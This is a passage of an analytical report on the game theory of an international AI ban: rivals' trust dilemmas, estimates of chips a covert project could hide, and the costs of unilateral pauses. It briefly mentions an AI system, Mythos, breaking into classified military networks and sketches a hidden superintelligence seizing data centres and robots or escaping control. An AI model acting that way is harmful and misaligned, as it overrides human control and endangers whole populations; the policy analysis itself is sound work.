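With Fudenberg and Koh's illustrative parameters and an average delay of two units of time, low confidence means below about 9% and high confidence means above about 17%. These thresholds are very low, partly because a race in this model always ends in disaster, so a firm has little to lose by trusting its rival. Another reason is that all rational firms have the same preferences and everyone knows it, so fear cannot spread through a chain of slightly less cautious firms. The model also leaves out domination, so a firm that falls behind loses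 profits, but its rival cannot conquer it.

Better monitoring doesn't always help in this model. Learning quickly that a rival has stopped makes it safer to stop first, but it also reduces what a firm loses by continuing until its rival stops. At about 8% confidence, somewhat faster news eliminates the equilibrium in which both firms stop together, and stopping becomes an equilibrium again only when news is much faster.

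### What talking can repair

In Baliga and Sjöström's model, an arms control treaty with no authority to enforce it is "cheap talk", meaning that sending a message carries no direct penalty and commits nobody. Every government wants its rival not to build, whatever it plans to do itself, so each has a reason to sound peaceful, which makes such messages hard to believe. Baliga and Sjöström prove that the obvious way to use them, in which the more aggressive governments admit to being hawks and the rest say they are doves, makes an arms race certain.

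A less obvious scheme works. They divide governments into three groups by how willing they are to build:

- Very tough governments say "Dove" and then build.
- Fairly tough governments say "Hawk". They care most about matching whatever their rival does.
- Normal governments say "Dove" and mean it.

If both sides say "Hawk", neither builds, because both have shown they are willing to hold back if the other does. If one says "Hawk" and the other "Dove", both build. If both say "Dove", a normal government holds back and accepts a small risk that the other side is lying.

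That risk stays small because the fairly tough governments have identified themselves. Otherwise, fear of the governments that always build would lead the fairly tough ones to build, and fear of those would lead the cautious ones to build too. Baliga and Sjöström show that when governments that always build are rare enough, this kind of talk cuts the probability of an arms race from one to almost zero.

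Talking solves only part of the problem. A normal government that faces a very tough one will hold back while its rival builds, and Baliga and Sjöström show that no cheap talk can prevent this without making an arms race certain again. Under a ban on superintelligence, the government that held back could lose everything. The two sides also aren't guaranteed to reach the good equilibrium. They could ignore each other's messages, or settle into a different pattern of talk that avoids an arms race only about half the time.

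The result also requires μ, the value of being ahead, to be small. Baliga and Sjöström say that talks don't help when the advantage of moving first is large enough, because the game is then likely to be a prisoner's dilemma. A decisive strategic advantage makes d, the loss from being behind, large for every government, but μ is large only for a government that wants to dominate others, and talks with such a government will not help.

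Inspections can give a government information about what its rival does as well as what it says, but a state that refuses them need not be hiding anything. In *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, Baliga and Sjostrom modeled a small country facing a big one. They found that a country that keeps its opponent guessing has less reason to acquire weapons, because the doubt provides some of the same deterrence. It also risks being attacked over weapons it does not have. Between two great powers under a ban, that sort of ambiguity would give each side more reason to suspect the other.

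### Four possible worlds

A trust dilemma is only one of the situations two states could be in. The model by Roussel and colleagues shows when it arises and when the states face a different problem. It has four variables:

- the capability gap between the leading state and the one behind it
- the winner's advantage, W, which runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the winner takes everything
- the cost of losing control, C, measured against the value of winning safely, which counts as 1
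- technological uncertainty, σ, which makes it harder to predict who will win

In the model, each state either pauses, which carries no risk, or races. Racing improves a state's odds of beating a rival that has paused, but it carries the 15% chance of catastrophe mentioned earlier. That figure is a rough guess because it is based on surveys of AI researchers about broader dangers than a race between governments.

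Two thresholds then decide what each state does. Let L be the chance that the state loses if both sides make the same choice, and let B = 0.15/σ. A state should pause alongside a rival that pauses if

C ≥ (W / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−B)) × L − 1

It should pause even if its rival races when

C ≥ (0.85W / 0.15) × (e^B − 1) × L − 1

The two states' thresholds combine to give four worlds. In Safe Harmony, the only stable outcome is that both states pause, and in Preemption it is that both race. In Trust, both outcomes are stable, and the states are in a trust dilemma. In Subversion, the leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe, while the state behind races because it sees a chance to overtake.

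The table shows the values of C that produce each world in a winner-takes-all race with σ at 0.1. The values follow from the formulas, and the worlds are sorted by which outcomes are stable.

| Leader's chance of winning if both make the same choice | Preemption | Subversion | Trust | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | below 1.6 | none | 1.6 to 8.9 | above 8.9 |
| 70% | below 2.6 | none | 2.6 to 4.9 | above 4.9 |
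| 90% | below 1.0 | 1.0 to 3.7 | none | above 3.7 |

Suspicion of a rival changes the outcome only in the Trust world. In Preemption, a state would race even if it trusted its rival completely, and in Safe Harmony, both states pause without needing any promises. The Trust world covers the widest range of conditions when the rivals are evenly matched, and it disappears once the leader has about a 79% chance of winning. With a larger lead, the state behind may prefer to race even when it knows that the leader has paused.

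Evenly matched states should pause together at a lower C if winning matters less or is harder to predict. Lowering W to 0.7 reduces this threshold from 1.6 to 0.8. Doubling σ to 0.2 has about the same effect, and it also reduces the C at which a state should pause regardless of its rival, from 8.9 to 2.2.

Roussel and colleagues leave verification out of their model, though they note that a moratorium could be in both states' interest and still be unworkable because neither can check on the other. The model therefore shows which conditions produce the Trust world, but not which of its two outcomes the states would reach. It also assumes that both sides know how large the capability gap is. Roussel and colleagues expect that uncertainty about the gap would make a moratorium easier to sustain, though they have not modelled this. Baliga and Sjöström's result suggests that uncertainty about a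 rival's intentions would make it harder. A hidden project would create both kinds of uncertainty.

### Whether fear of AI removes the temptation

Governments frightened enough of AI to sign a ban might also be too frightened to cheat on it. A participant in an online discussion of Plan A, a 2026 proposal by the forecasting group AI Futures Project for cooperation between the United States and China, argued that if both countries had the political will for such a plan, probably neither would even want a covert project.

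The reply was that game theory doesn't work that way, because each country can always gain power over the other by building an AI somewhat more capable than would be best for everyone. If both think AI is very dangerous, they will agree on a lower cap and then cheat on it. On this view, fear determines how low the cap is, but compliance depends on other things, such as transparency. Another possibility raised in the discussion was that countries sometimes keep their word out of honour. They do, but this is a separate reason from fear.

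The objection holds for small breaches. Suppose two governments set the cap at the point where a little more capability would add as much danger as benefit to the two combined. A state that slightly exceeds the cap gets the whole advantage but shares the small added danger with its rival. This is true however low the cap is.

The argument that suspicion can break an agreement is less convincing for superintelligence, which would be far past any cap a frightened government would accept. A state that secretly built one would face the full danger itself. If it thought that danger was large enough, it would not want to build one even if it fully trusted its rival to comply. A limit set well below the dangerous level, such as the one in MIRI's draft agreement, also makes a small breach less rewarding. But a government could still reach superintelligence through a series of small breaches, each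 of which seemed worthwhile at the time.

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) offers some support to both sides of this dispute. Fudenberg and Koh again model two firms, and think their results might also apply to the United States and China. Each firm can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety research advances at a constant speed g, which is slower than the firms' top speed of 1. There is no danger while AI capabilities stay at or below the level that safety research can handle. Above that level, the risk of a disaster rises or stays the same as the gap widens.

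A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β. Fudenberg and Koh sum up the danger of a race that starts from the safe level in a single number, the effective hazard, and compare it with two cutoffs:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium, and the firms cannot keep to the safe pace together.
- Between that and (1 − g)α, racing and keeping to a safe pace are both equilibria.
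- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

For example, if α is 2, β is 1 and safety research moves at half the firms' top speed, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Above the upper cutoff, a firm in the lead does better to slow down for a while even if its rival will never stop racing. So enough danger can remove the temptation, as the optimists about Plan A believed. The middle range, in which the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other, has a width of (1 − g)β, so the range in which firms need to trust each other is wider when a rival's progress hurts more.

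These results assume that each firm can see its rival's progress immediately. Fudenberg and Koh also consider the case where a firm's work stays hidden for a fixed period, which lets the firm build up a lead before its rival responds. In the low range, joint pacing remains impossible. In the middle range, it survives only if the hidden period is short enough, provided the risk never climbs too high as the race goes on. In the high range, it survives however long the hidden period is.

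When progress is hidden, though, racing is also an equilibrium for the two firms at every level of danger, because neither can do better by changing course alone if each expects the other to race in secret. This equilibrium meets a looser standard of stability than the one used when progress is visible.

Pacing could be easier or harder for governments to sustain than for the firms in this model. The firms count a disaster only as lost profit, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if they cared about the harm to everybody else. A government presumably cares more about its citizens' survival than a firm does, but it may also fear permanent domination by a rival. The model does not capture that fear, because the losing firm still earns profits, though smaller ones.

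## How far a hidden project could get

So far, this report has treated the chance that a covert project succeeds as an input to a formula. If that chance is very small, a frightened government has much less reason to respond to suspicion by starting its own secret project. Several groups have tried to estimate what resources a covert project would have. Their estimates all involve a lot of guesswork, but they are more useful than a general fear that the rival might "break out".

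### What a covert project needs

A covert project needs AI chips, electricity to run them, researchers, and algorithms, meaning the methods that turn computing power into a capable system.

Chips are probably the hardest of these to get. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced logic chips, and that only ASML makes the lithography machines needed to make them. They think no state could run a secret factory for frontier AI chips today, and that this will probably stay true for some years. A covert project would therefore depend mostly on chips made before the ban. The usual unit for such stocks is the H100-equivalent, which is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, an AI chip from 2022.

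A hidden project would need a lot of electricity, but a great power could supply it. Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), put the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts. At that rate, 1.5 million would draw about 2 gigawatts, roughly the output of two large nuclear reactors. If performance per watt keeps improving 1.6-fold a year, chips three years newer will need about a quarter of the power for the same work.

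MIRI's team estimates that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and thinks that a few hundred of them are critical. One team member guesses that if the best 500 stopped working on frontier AI, algorithms would improve at about a third of their current rate. A great power could probably find a few hundred able people for a hidden project, though perhaps not the best ones if most researchers supported the ban.

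A project with 10,000 H100s running at 40% of their rated speed would pass the training limit in MIRI's draft agreement in about three days, and could train a model like DeepSeek-R1 in under two weeks. But DeepSeek-R1 is nowhere near superintelligence, and nobody knows how much computing power a superintelligence would take. Forecasters therefore tend to estimate how fast the whole industry would advance with all of its chips, and then how much slower a project with a small fraction of them would be.

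### What Plan A's authors estimate

The most detailed estimates come from Plan A, the proposed deal between the United States and China at the centre of *AI 2040*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. *AI 2040* recommends the deal rather than predicting it. Under the plan, the two governments jointly control the supply of new chips, track down the existing ones, and move nearly all of them into data centres that each side can audit. AI development then continues more slowly, under a ceiling that both countries raise together, whereas MIRI's draft would stop development outright. Legal AI systems reach the level of top human experts in the mid-2030s, and nobody builds superintelligence until about 2040.

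The group's main figures for a covert project are these:

- A competent Chinese effort that began diverting chips a year before the deal could get between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing capacity without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. This is an 80% interval.
- The median estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents. It doesn't allow for the chance that the United States finds the project later.
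- One branch of the scenario follows a covert project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world as a whole has about 200 million at the start of 2029.
- In that branch, the covert project matches top human experts in about 2043 and reaches superintelligence in about 2044.

If the world total is 200 million H100-equivalents, the interval runs from 200,000 to 2.8 million, and the median is 0.75% of the total. The project in the scenario has 0.25%, a third of the median, so its slow progress shouldn't be taken as typical.

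In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, who did some of the writing for the plan, supposes that the two governments find 98.5% of existing chips and a rival hides the other 1.5%, or about 3 million H100-equivalents. He reports that such a project would need "somewhere north of a decade" to gain a decisive strategic advantage. That estimate looks optimistic, because a project in the scenario takes about 14 years with a sixth as many chips, and six times the chips should make it noticeably faster.

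In the AI Futures Project's scenario of an open race, superintelligence arrives in 2031, about a year after Plan A would be fully in force. One reader asked why a covert project would need more than ten years to do one year of work, especially when the deal obliges everyone else to publish their research. The group replied that computing power is a key driver of progress and the covert project has very little of it.

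A rough calculation (a simplification, not the group's own model) shows what that reply requires. About half of the 200 million H100-equivalents would be doing AI research, so a project with 500,000 would have 1/200 of the research computing. If progress slowed in proportion, a year of the larger effort's work would take the project 200 years. If progress slowed only with the square root of computing, because extra chips bring diminishing returns, it would take about 14 years, which happens to match the scenario. On the square-root assumption, the median project of 1.5 million would take about 8 years, and one of 2.8 million about 6. The claim that a covert project needs more than a decade therefore depends a fair amount on how many chips the project has.

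The estimates also assume that the United States carries out the plan competently and that China starts preparing only a year ahead. They cover only a Chinese project. A Chinese official worried about an American project would need a separate estimate, which would probably be higher because American companies own far more chips.

### Other estimates of hidden chips

A member of MIRI's team has guessed that chips equivalent to between 10,000 and 500,000 H100s would escape monitoring under the organisation's own draft agreement, but warned that nobody knows. The top of that range equals the size of the project in the Plan A scenario, while a project at the bottom would need a century of work under the square-root rule. The same person expects the number of unmonitored chips to fall over time as they wear out.

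These are forecasts about agreements that don't exist, and the nearest thing to real evidence is chip smuggling. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. The median is about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's.

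Epoch AI, a research group, made this estimate in two ways. One method took the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents of diverted or missing chips described in indictments and press investigations, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. This gave a median of about 530,000. The other multiplied the number of sellers on China's grey market by the volume each one handles, and gave about 700,000. The published range combines the two. The biggest unknown is the share of smuggling that comes to light, which Epoch AI assumes is between 10% and 80%, with a median of 25%.

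An earlier estimate is consistent with this. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. But Epoch AI took much of its method for the grey market from CNAS, so the two estimates are not independent.

Koopmanschap and Barten use production figures to set a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. Epoch AI had matched 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace most of the rest. That would leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for, which is roughly the most a hidden cluster could contain.

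| Estimate | What it counts | H100-equivalents | Share of world stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, 80% interval | Chips China could divert before a deal | 200,000 to 2.8 million | 0.1% to 1.4% |
| AI Futures Project, scenario | Chips in one covert project | 500,000 | 0.25% |
| MIRI team member | Chips that escape monitoring | 10,000 to 500,000 | 0.05% to 2.3% |
| Epoch AI | Chips smuggled to China through 2025 | 290,000 to 1.6 million | 1.3% to 7% |
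| Koopmanschap and Barten | Chips with no known owner | about 1 million chips | about 5% |

The first two rows show shares of the 200 million H100-equivalents that the AI Futures Project expects in 2029. The MIRI and Epoch AI rows show shares of the stock at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI's figures imply was about 22 million H100-equivalents. The last row counts chips of all kinds, so it shows a share of the 20.2 million chips.

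As a share, the smuggling is well above what Plan A predicts a rival would hide. That doesn't prove the prediction wrong, because the smugglers faced an American enforcement agency with a budget of $191 million, and the government of the country they were supplying was not helping to stop them. They also only had to get the chips into China, whereas a covert project would have to hide them from inspectors for years. On the other hand, a determined state might do better than a loose network of traders. The smuggling figures do make it hard to believe that a ban would leave only a few thousand chips unaccounted for.

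Plan A's median covert project would have a small share of the computing stock that forecasters expect in 2029, but that share would still be large by 2025 standards. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 2 million H100-equivalents in total at the end of 2025. The covert project would have three quarters of that, which is more than twice what the American AI company xAI had at the time.

### What would make a hidden project faster

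All of these estimates are based on chip counts, but a better algorithm gets more out of the same chips. If a covert project found algorithms ten times as efficient, its 500,000 H100-equivalents would do the work of 5 million, and the square-root rule would cut its 14 years to between four and five. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that algorithmic progress steadily reduces the computing power a dangerous system needs, so a limit that is safe when governments sign a ban may not stay safe.

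People disagree about whether a small project could make such progress by itself. The MIRI team member cites early research in which about two thirds of recent algorithmic innovations needed less computing power than 16 H100s. But a commenter on Plan A said that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large-scale computing. If the commenter is right, a project with few chips will also make less algorithmic progress. Both claims could be partly true, since many ideas begin with small experiments but need large ones to show that they work at scale.

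A covert project can also use what everyone else discovers. This is a particular problem for Plan A, which requires companies to make their research public. Plan A accepts that covert projects would immediately get any new method, so it calls for legal AI systems to improve mainly through more chips, which a hidden project can't copy. MIRI's draft would outlaw the research itself, leaving less to copy, but inspectors would then have to check what researchers are working on as well as where the chips are.

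The worst case is an algorithm so efficient that a superintelligence could run on modest hardware, which would make limits on chips of little use. One reader thought researchers would probably find one if they kept sharing results freely, and wanted the law to restrict what researchers could publish. Someone replied that if American and Chinese officials oversaw each other's laboratories, both governments would learn of the discovery, and only their own fear of losing control would stop them from running the system in secret.

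AI systems that do AI research could also speed up a covert project, and they already do some of this work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR, which evaluates AI systems and had access to the company's internal data, wouldn't be surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning in detail. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that the models Anthropic had in July may already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for automated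 research, though it agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

AI systems that do research would help a covert project that has few human researchers, and unlike people, they don't defect or talk to journalists. But they run on chips, which the project is also short of. Anthropic got its speed-up with the computing budget of a leading AI company, and a hidden project could run far fewer copies of the same model. METR's finding therefore weakens the argument that a covert project would run out of skilled people more than it weakens the argument that it would have too few chips.

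The finding matters more for when a ban should start. The MIRI team member wrote that AI systems were not yet good enough to drive AI research, and that one of the main reasons to reach an agreement early was that they might soon be. METR's assessment suggests that this stage has begun. Plan A's deal starts about a year before AI systems can take over all of a company's programming. Plan A says that an earlier start would be even better, and that covert projects become much more worrying if the deal starts later. Under the square-root rule, a project with a two-hundredth of the research computing would need about 28 years to reach superintelligence if the ban began when an open race was two years away from it, and about seven years if the race was six months away.

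Chip failures, however, could slow a covert project. A participant in the discussion of Plan A believed that most AI chips fail after about five years of use. If so, a project that takes 14 years would need to replace its whole stock more than once, at a time when every new chip is supposed to go to a monitored data centre. The MIRI team member knew of no good estimates of how long chips last, so the size of this effect is unclear.

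### Why a total halt could make a small project more dangerous

A hidden project threatens other states only if it gets ahead of them. In a managed slowdown, the AI systems that everyone can legally use keep improving, so a covert project with few chips falls further behind each year. After a total halt, those systems stop improving, and even a very slow covert project will overtake them if it keeps going.

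In reply to a reader who proposed dismantling the world's chip industry, the AI Futures Project argued that a covert project with 100,000 GPUs (the chips that do most AI work) would gain little strategic advantage under Plan A but might gain a lot under a halt. In its scenario, governments in 2040 are still arguing about how to restart AI development safely, while the covert project has made its algorithms 10 to 100 times as efficient as they were in 2030 and is a few years from fully automating AI research. Its 100,000 GPUs could then do as much as 1 to 10 million GPUs running 2030 algorithms.

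A halt also has to last longer than Plan A, which is supposed to end in superintelligence by about 2040, four years before the scenario's covert project would reach it. MIRI's halt could last for decades, which would give a covert project that needs 14 years plenty of time.

The reader who made the proposal thought Plan A was the more vulnerable plan. Plan A fills the world with data centres and robots, and someone who secretly built a smarter AI could use it to plan the capture of a few percent of them. In a world that had given up advanced chips, a hidden superintelligence would have no robot factories or giant data centres to take over, so it would have to build them, and other countries would notice. The AI Futures Project answered that it wasn't obvious which plan was safer.

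Both sides seem right about the danger they describe. A small project can get ahead more easily under a halt, but it has more to seize if it gets ahead under a slowdown. A slowdown also means that people deliberately keep building more capable AI, and Scher and colleagues consider a halt the only acceptable way to deal with the risk of AI takeover. A government that mostly fears its rival might therefore prefer something like Plan A, while one that mostly fears losing control of AI has good reason to prefer a halt and accept a greater risk from hidden projects.

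### Whether superintelligence would be decisive

Even a covert project that succeeds might not bring dominance. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe how advocates of racing expect advanced AI to produce it. AI systems would take over most or all labour, and large groups of them working together would speed up economic and technological progress. The leading state would then turn its economic and technological superiority into military superiority. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant this for the sake of argument in much of their paper, but they doubt that winning a race would be enough to achieve dominance.

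The steps are harder for a hidden project than for an open one. A state cannot hide an economic boom or a large build-up of robots and drones. The reader who wanted to dismantle the chip industry pointed out that the exception would be a superintelligence that could produce an unbeatable army from a basement. Another commenter, who had worked in industry, thought that even fast-moving robot factories would take years to build because of permits, raw materials and the variety of problems inside a factory. The AI Futures Project expects this to go faster because it thinks companies close to automating AI research are probably also close to robots that can build and run power plants and chip factories.

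A superintelligence might gain power without factories by breaking into military command networks, as Mythos did with classified American systems, or by helping design a weapon that a small team could make. This is probably the strongest reason to fear a hidden project, but it assumes that the attack would work the first time against nuclear forces designed to survive a surprise attack.

Although a halt is stricter than Plan A, it would leave a hidden superintelligence facing weaker opposition. Under Plan A, states that keep the agreement would have millions or even billions of AI systems at the level of top human experts, and could use many of them for defence. After a halt, they would have only the systems that existed when it began.

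The strongest reason to expect a decisive advantage is the possibility of an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI systems speed up AI research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that people who expect one have more reason to think that the first state to reach advanced AI would soon be far ahead of everyone else. A covert project short of chips would improve slowly if progress depends heavily on them. If progress depends mostly on better algorithms, the shortage might hardly matter, and the project could pull ahead before anyone else knew there was a race.

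If superintelligence doesn't bring dominance, losing the race to build it is much less frightening. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that the other states could then resist the winner, at least if they acted together, and might catch up in time.

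## What a state loses by holding back alone

A state can hold back alone by slowing or stopping its own AI development while a rival races openly, or by complying with a ban while its rival cheats. It stands to lose different things in each case, though people who argue for cheating often treat the two as the same danger.

A state that races openly can use all of its chips and researchers, so it moves fast. But a rival that has paused can see this and resume when its lead gets too small. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted.

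Cheating with hidden chips is much slower than racing openly. It takes about 14 years in the Plan A scenario, but the complying state might not notice until it is too late to respond. A project is unlikely to be both secret and as fast as an open race.

### How long a leader can stop

Gan models what happens when the leading country holds back and the country behind it does not. Capability runs from 0, where AI automates machine learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. The follower advances through its own research and by absorbing the leader's results. It absorbs more when it is further behind, because there is more to learn. In the simplest version:

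follower's speed = a + δG

Here a is the speed of the follower's own research, G is the capability gap, and δ is the share of the gap that absorption closes each month. If the leader stops, the follower catches up after

T = ln(1 + u) / δ

where u is δG/a at the moment the leader stops, or how much of the follower's progress it absorbs for each unit it makes itself.

Suppose the follower is six months behind and u is 3.9. The follower closes the first half of the gap in just under four months. By then it has less left to absorb, so the second half takes just over eight. The leader can therefore stop for about 12 months, twice its lead, before the follower catches up.

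In Gan's fuller version, which adds growing computing power and AI that speeds up research, the follower initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader. Gan calculated this share from the AI Futures Project's estimates of a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time, rather than measuring it in China. It is how much the follower must be absorbing for both estimates to be true. In the simple version, a 12-month catch-up implies a share of 94% if the lead is four months and 58% if it is eight.

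The essay *America First* suggests that if Chinese progress depends heavily on American models, the United States could slow both countries by slowing down alone. The essay calls this speculation and notes that Chinese laboratories have also invented techniques that American ones now use. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) attributes part of Chinese companies' progress to distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. Anthropic competes with these companies, so it has an interest in that explanation, and nobody has measured how much of their progress comes from distillation.

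Twelve months may be too long. In Gan's calibration, the follower's own research runs at 13% of the leader's pace. Gan assumes that research speed grows with the square root of computing power, so that pace corresponds to about 1.7% of the leader's computing power, which seems closer to a covert project than to China's open effort. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the American advantage in computing power at about nine to one. Under Gan's assumption, China's own research would then run at about a third of the American pace. Gan's variations with a stronger follower imply a catch-up time of 7.6 to 9.1 months in that case. A follower that kept pace entirely through its own research would need only six months.

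A leader that stops eventually loses its lead, because the follower's own research continues after it has absorbed everything the leader knows. A leader that only slows down can stay ahead if it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research. In Gan's calibration, this takes less than 1% of the leader's computing power, compared with 50% at full speed. But a leader that only matches that pace ends up barely ahead, with almost no time to react if the follower speeds up.

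A state that holds back alone can be overtaken and still finish first. Gan considers a follower that breaks a joint 36-month pause at the start while the leader waits until the end. The follower passes the leader's paused level after 12 months, but then slows down because it has nobody ahead to learn from. The leader restarts on schedule and reaches the top of the scale first, in month 39.6. In this scenario, a temporary lead is decisive only if the follower can do something irreversible with it, such as disarming the leader.

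### When limits at home raise the risk for everyone

A leader can hold back in several ways, some of which backfire when the follower is racing. The table shows the chance of a catastrophe (a catastrophic failure or loss of control of AI) in Gan's scenario. The main figures assume that the first country to reach the top of the scale ends the danger from both countries' AI, perhaps by intervening to stop the other. The last column drops this assumption.

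| What the leader does | Chance of catastrophe | From the leader's AI | From the follower's AI | If the first to finish doesn't end the danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 67% | 13% | 99% |
| Pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 19% | 10% | 94% |
| Pauses for 12 months and uses the chips to serve customers | 71% | 53% | 18% | 96% |
| Limits capability research to 5% of computing power, with 25% for safety | 41% | 11% | 31% | 86% |
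| Does AI research only with older models | 87% | 51% | 36% | 97% |
| Keeps its monthly risk below a ceiling | 97% | 49% | 47% | 99% |

The last two policies cut the risk from the leader's own AI from 75% to 68% and 65%, but they also give the follower time to catch up, because they slow the leader most near the end, when AI is most capable and most dangerous. Gan assumes that the follower learns about safety only half as fast, so the world then has two very dangerous projects instead of one. A fixed limit on research spreads the delay more evenly, and an early pause puts the delay when AI is least dangerous.

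The timing of a pause can matter even without a rival. In Gan's companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a 12-month pause at the start adds a little risk while the developer waits but reduces later risk by about seven times that amount. A pause that starts after month 12.8 raises the total risk, because the developer is holding a more dangerous model while it waits.

This raises a difficulty for some current proposals. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project said its best guess at the ideal regulation was a ceiling on risk, partly because a ceiling would slow companies down late in the process. By December the group preferred limits on the computing power that companies use for AI research. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days, at least at first, before using a significantly better model to improve the next one.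 This resembles the table's rule about older models, although Gan did not test Amodei's version.

I wouldn't put much weight on the percentages. The 80% rests on an assumed 75% chance of catastrophe if the leader goes at full speed for 18 months, a figure the AI Futures Project offered as an example. Gan also assumes that computing power doubles every six months, and chose the follower's safety record and how quickly safety research produces results. If the full-speed period lasts 36 months instead of 18, the best unilateral pause leaves a 49% chance of catastrophe, up from 29%. The most important assumption is that whoever finishes first ends the danger. If that's wrong, holding back alone does little, because the follower's project continues.

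### The state ahead and the state behind

The leader has more to give up by stopping, but a follower that cheats on a ban must first catch up, which gives the leader time. If the leader cheats, any progress it makes extends its existing lead. Gan can calculate how long a follower would take to catch up, but has to assume how much further a cheating leader would need to go before its advantage became decisive.

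The leader also keeps its chips while it holds back. Parrack argues that this is the real American advantage, since a lead of a few months in research matters less than a lead of several years in computing power. If the United States let its research lead shrink, it could later match China's pace with a fraction of its chips. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, by contrast, argues that national totals matter less than how much computing power China can concentrate in one laboratory, and that China has enough chips to match training runs on about 100,000 GPUs. But it expects a frontier model to need millions of GPUs by 2030 if current trends continue, which would make concentration harder.

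The follower is in a worse position than the leader, but a project of its own would also help it less. Suppose the follower's project has a 10% chance of finishing early enough to protect it and a 10% chance of escaping its control. Even if the leader is certain to succeed, the project removes no more risk than it adds. If the leader's project would remove 90% of the threat from the follower and also has a 10% chance of escaping control, it makes the leader safer when the follower's chance of success is above about 11%.

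So a purely defensive follower often loses little by holding back, because it probably couldn't have protected itself by racing anyway. It might still race in the hope of overtaking the leader, as in the Subversion outcome of Roussel and colleagues' model. It might also think that a project some way behind the leader's would deter an attack, in which case one in ten is too low an estimate of the chance that racing would protect it.

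### If the rival would lose control

The loss from holding back also depends on whether the rival could control what it built. According to an essay in Lawfare, coming second could mean annihilation in a war against an opponent whose AI gave it unassailable military dominance. But the opponent would need to control its AI to have that dominance, and Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks why anyone should assume that the United States would control its own.

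Suppose that one state holds back while its rival has a 20% chance of building superintelligence, and a 75% chance of losing control of it if it does. The state that holds back then faces a 15% chance of a disaster that destroys both countries and a 5% chance of being dominated by the rival. The rival gains over the other state only if it keeps control. The disaster would be just as bad whichever country built the system.

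A defender of racing could answer that a state with its own superintelligence might stop the rival's escaped system, or prevent the rival from building one. Gan assumes a version of this, that whoever finishes first ends the danger. If that is right, a state that holds back gives up a chance to protect everyone. But a state that races would have to finish first and keep control of its own system, and racing makes keeping control harder.

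### What the time can buy

Holding back helps more if the state spends the time on safety research. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause lowers the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 29% if the leader spends it on safety research, but only to 71% if it uses the freed computing power to serve customers. A year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the danger at every later level of capability by almost two thirds. If finishing first doesn't end the danger, the 12-month pause leaves a 94% chance of catastrophe, but this falls to 47% if the leader shares its results and the follower adopts half of its progress on safety.

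Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. Lifland (2026) replies in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier,” Part 2* that making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead. If Lifland is right, one country holding back can help but can't solve the problem without an agreement.

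A leader that slows down could also use the time to protect its work. If China can steal American models, racing may just give China better models. The AI Futures Project therefore thinks the United States could end up with a larger lead by slowing down while improving security. In Gan's scenario, if the follower absorbs results half as fast, the longest safe pause grows from 12 months to about 15, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 29% to 18%.

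Anthropic warns that a smaller lead can make AI less safe. Companies in a close race feel more pressure to skip precautions, and governments become reluctant to regulate them. A leader that uses up its whole lead on a pause may have to hurry afterwards, just as AI becomes most dangerous.

### Restraint as a signal

A state that holds back may also persuade its rival to do the same. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If talks fail and China seems determined to race regardless, he thinks the United States should resume research as slowly as it can without losing.

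The psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a similar approach to the Cold War in his 1962 book *An Alternative to War or Surrender*. He called it graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension-reduction, or GRIT. One side announces a small concession, carries it out on schedule and invites the other to respond in kind. It keeps taking small steps for a while even without a response, and takes larger ones if the other side reciprocates. Osgood insisted that no step should weaken a state's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons, so that a mistake about the rival's intentions would not be fatal.

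For a country leading in AI, a comparable first step might be a pause of two or three months, much less time than a follower needs to catch up. Some steps are probably too small to notice. Lifland reports that, in his group's model, Anthropic's six-week delay to one training run would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days.

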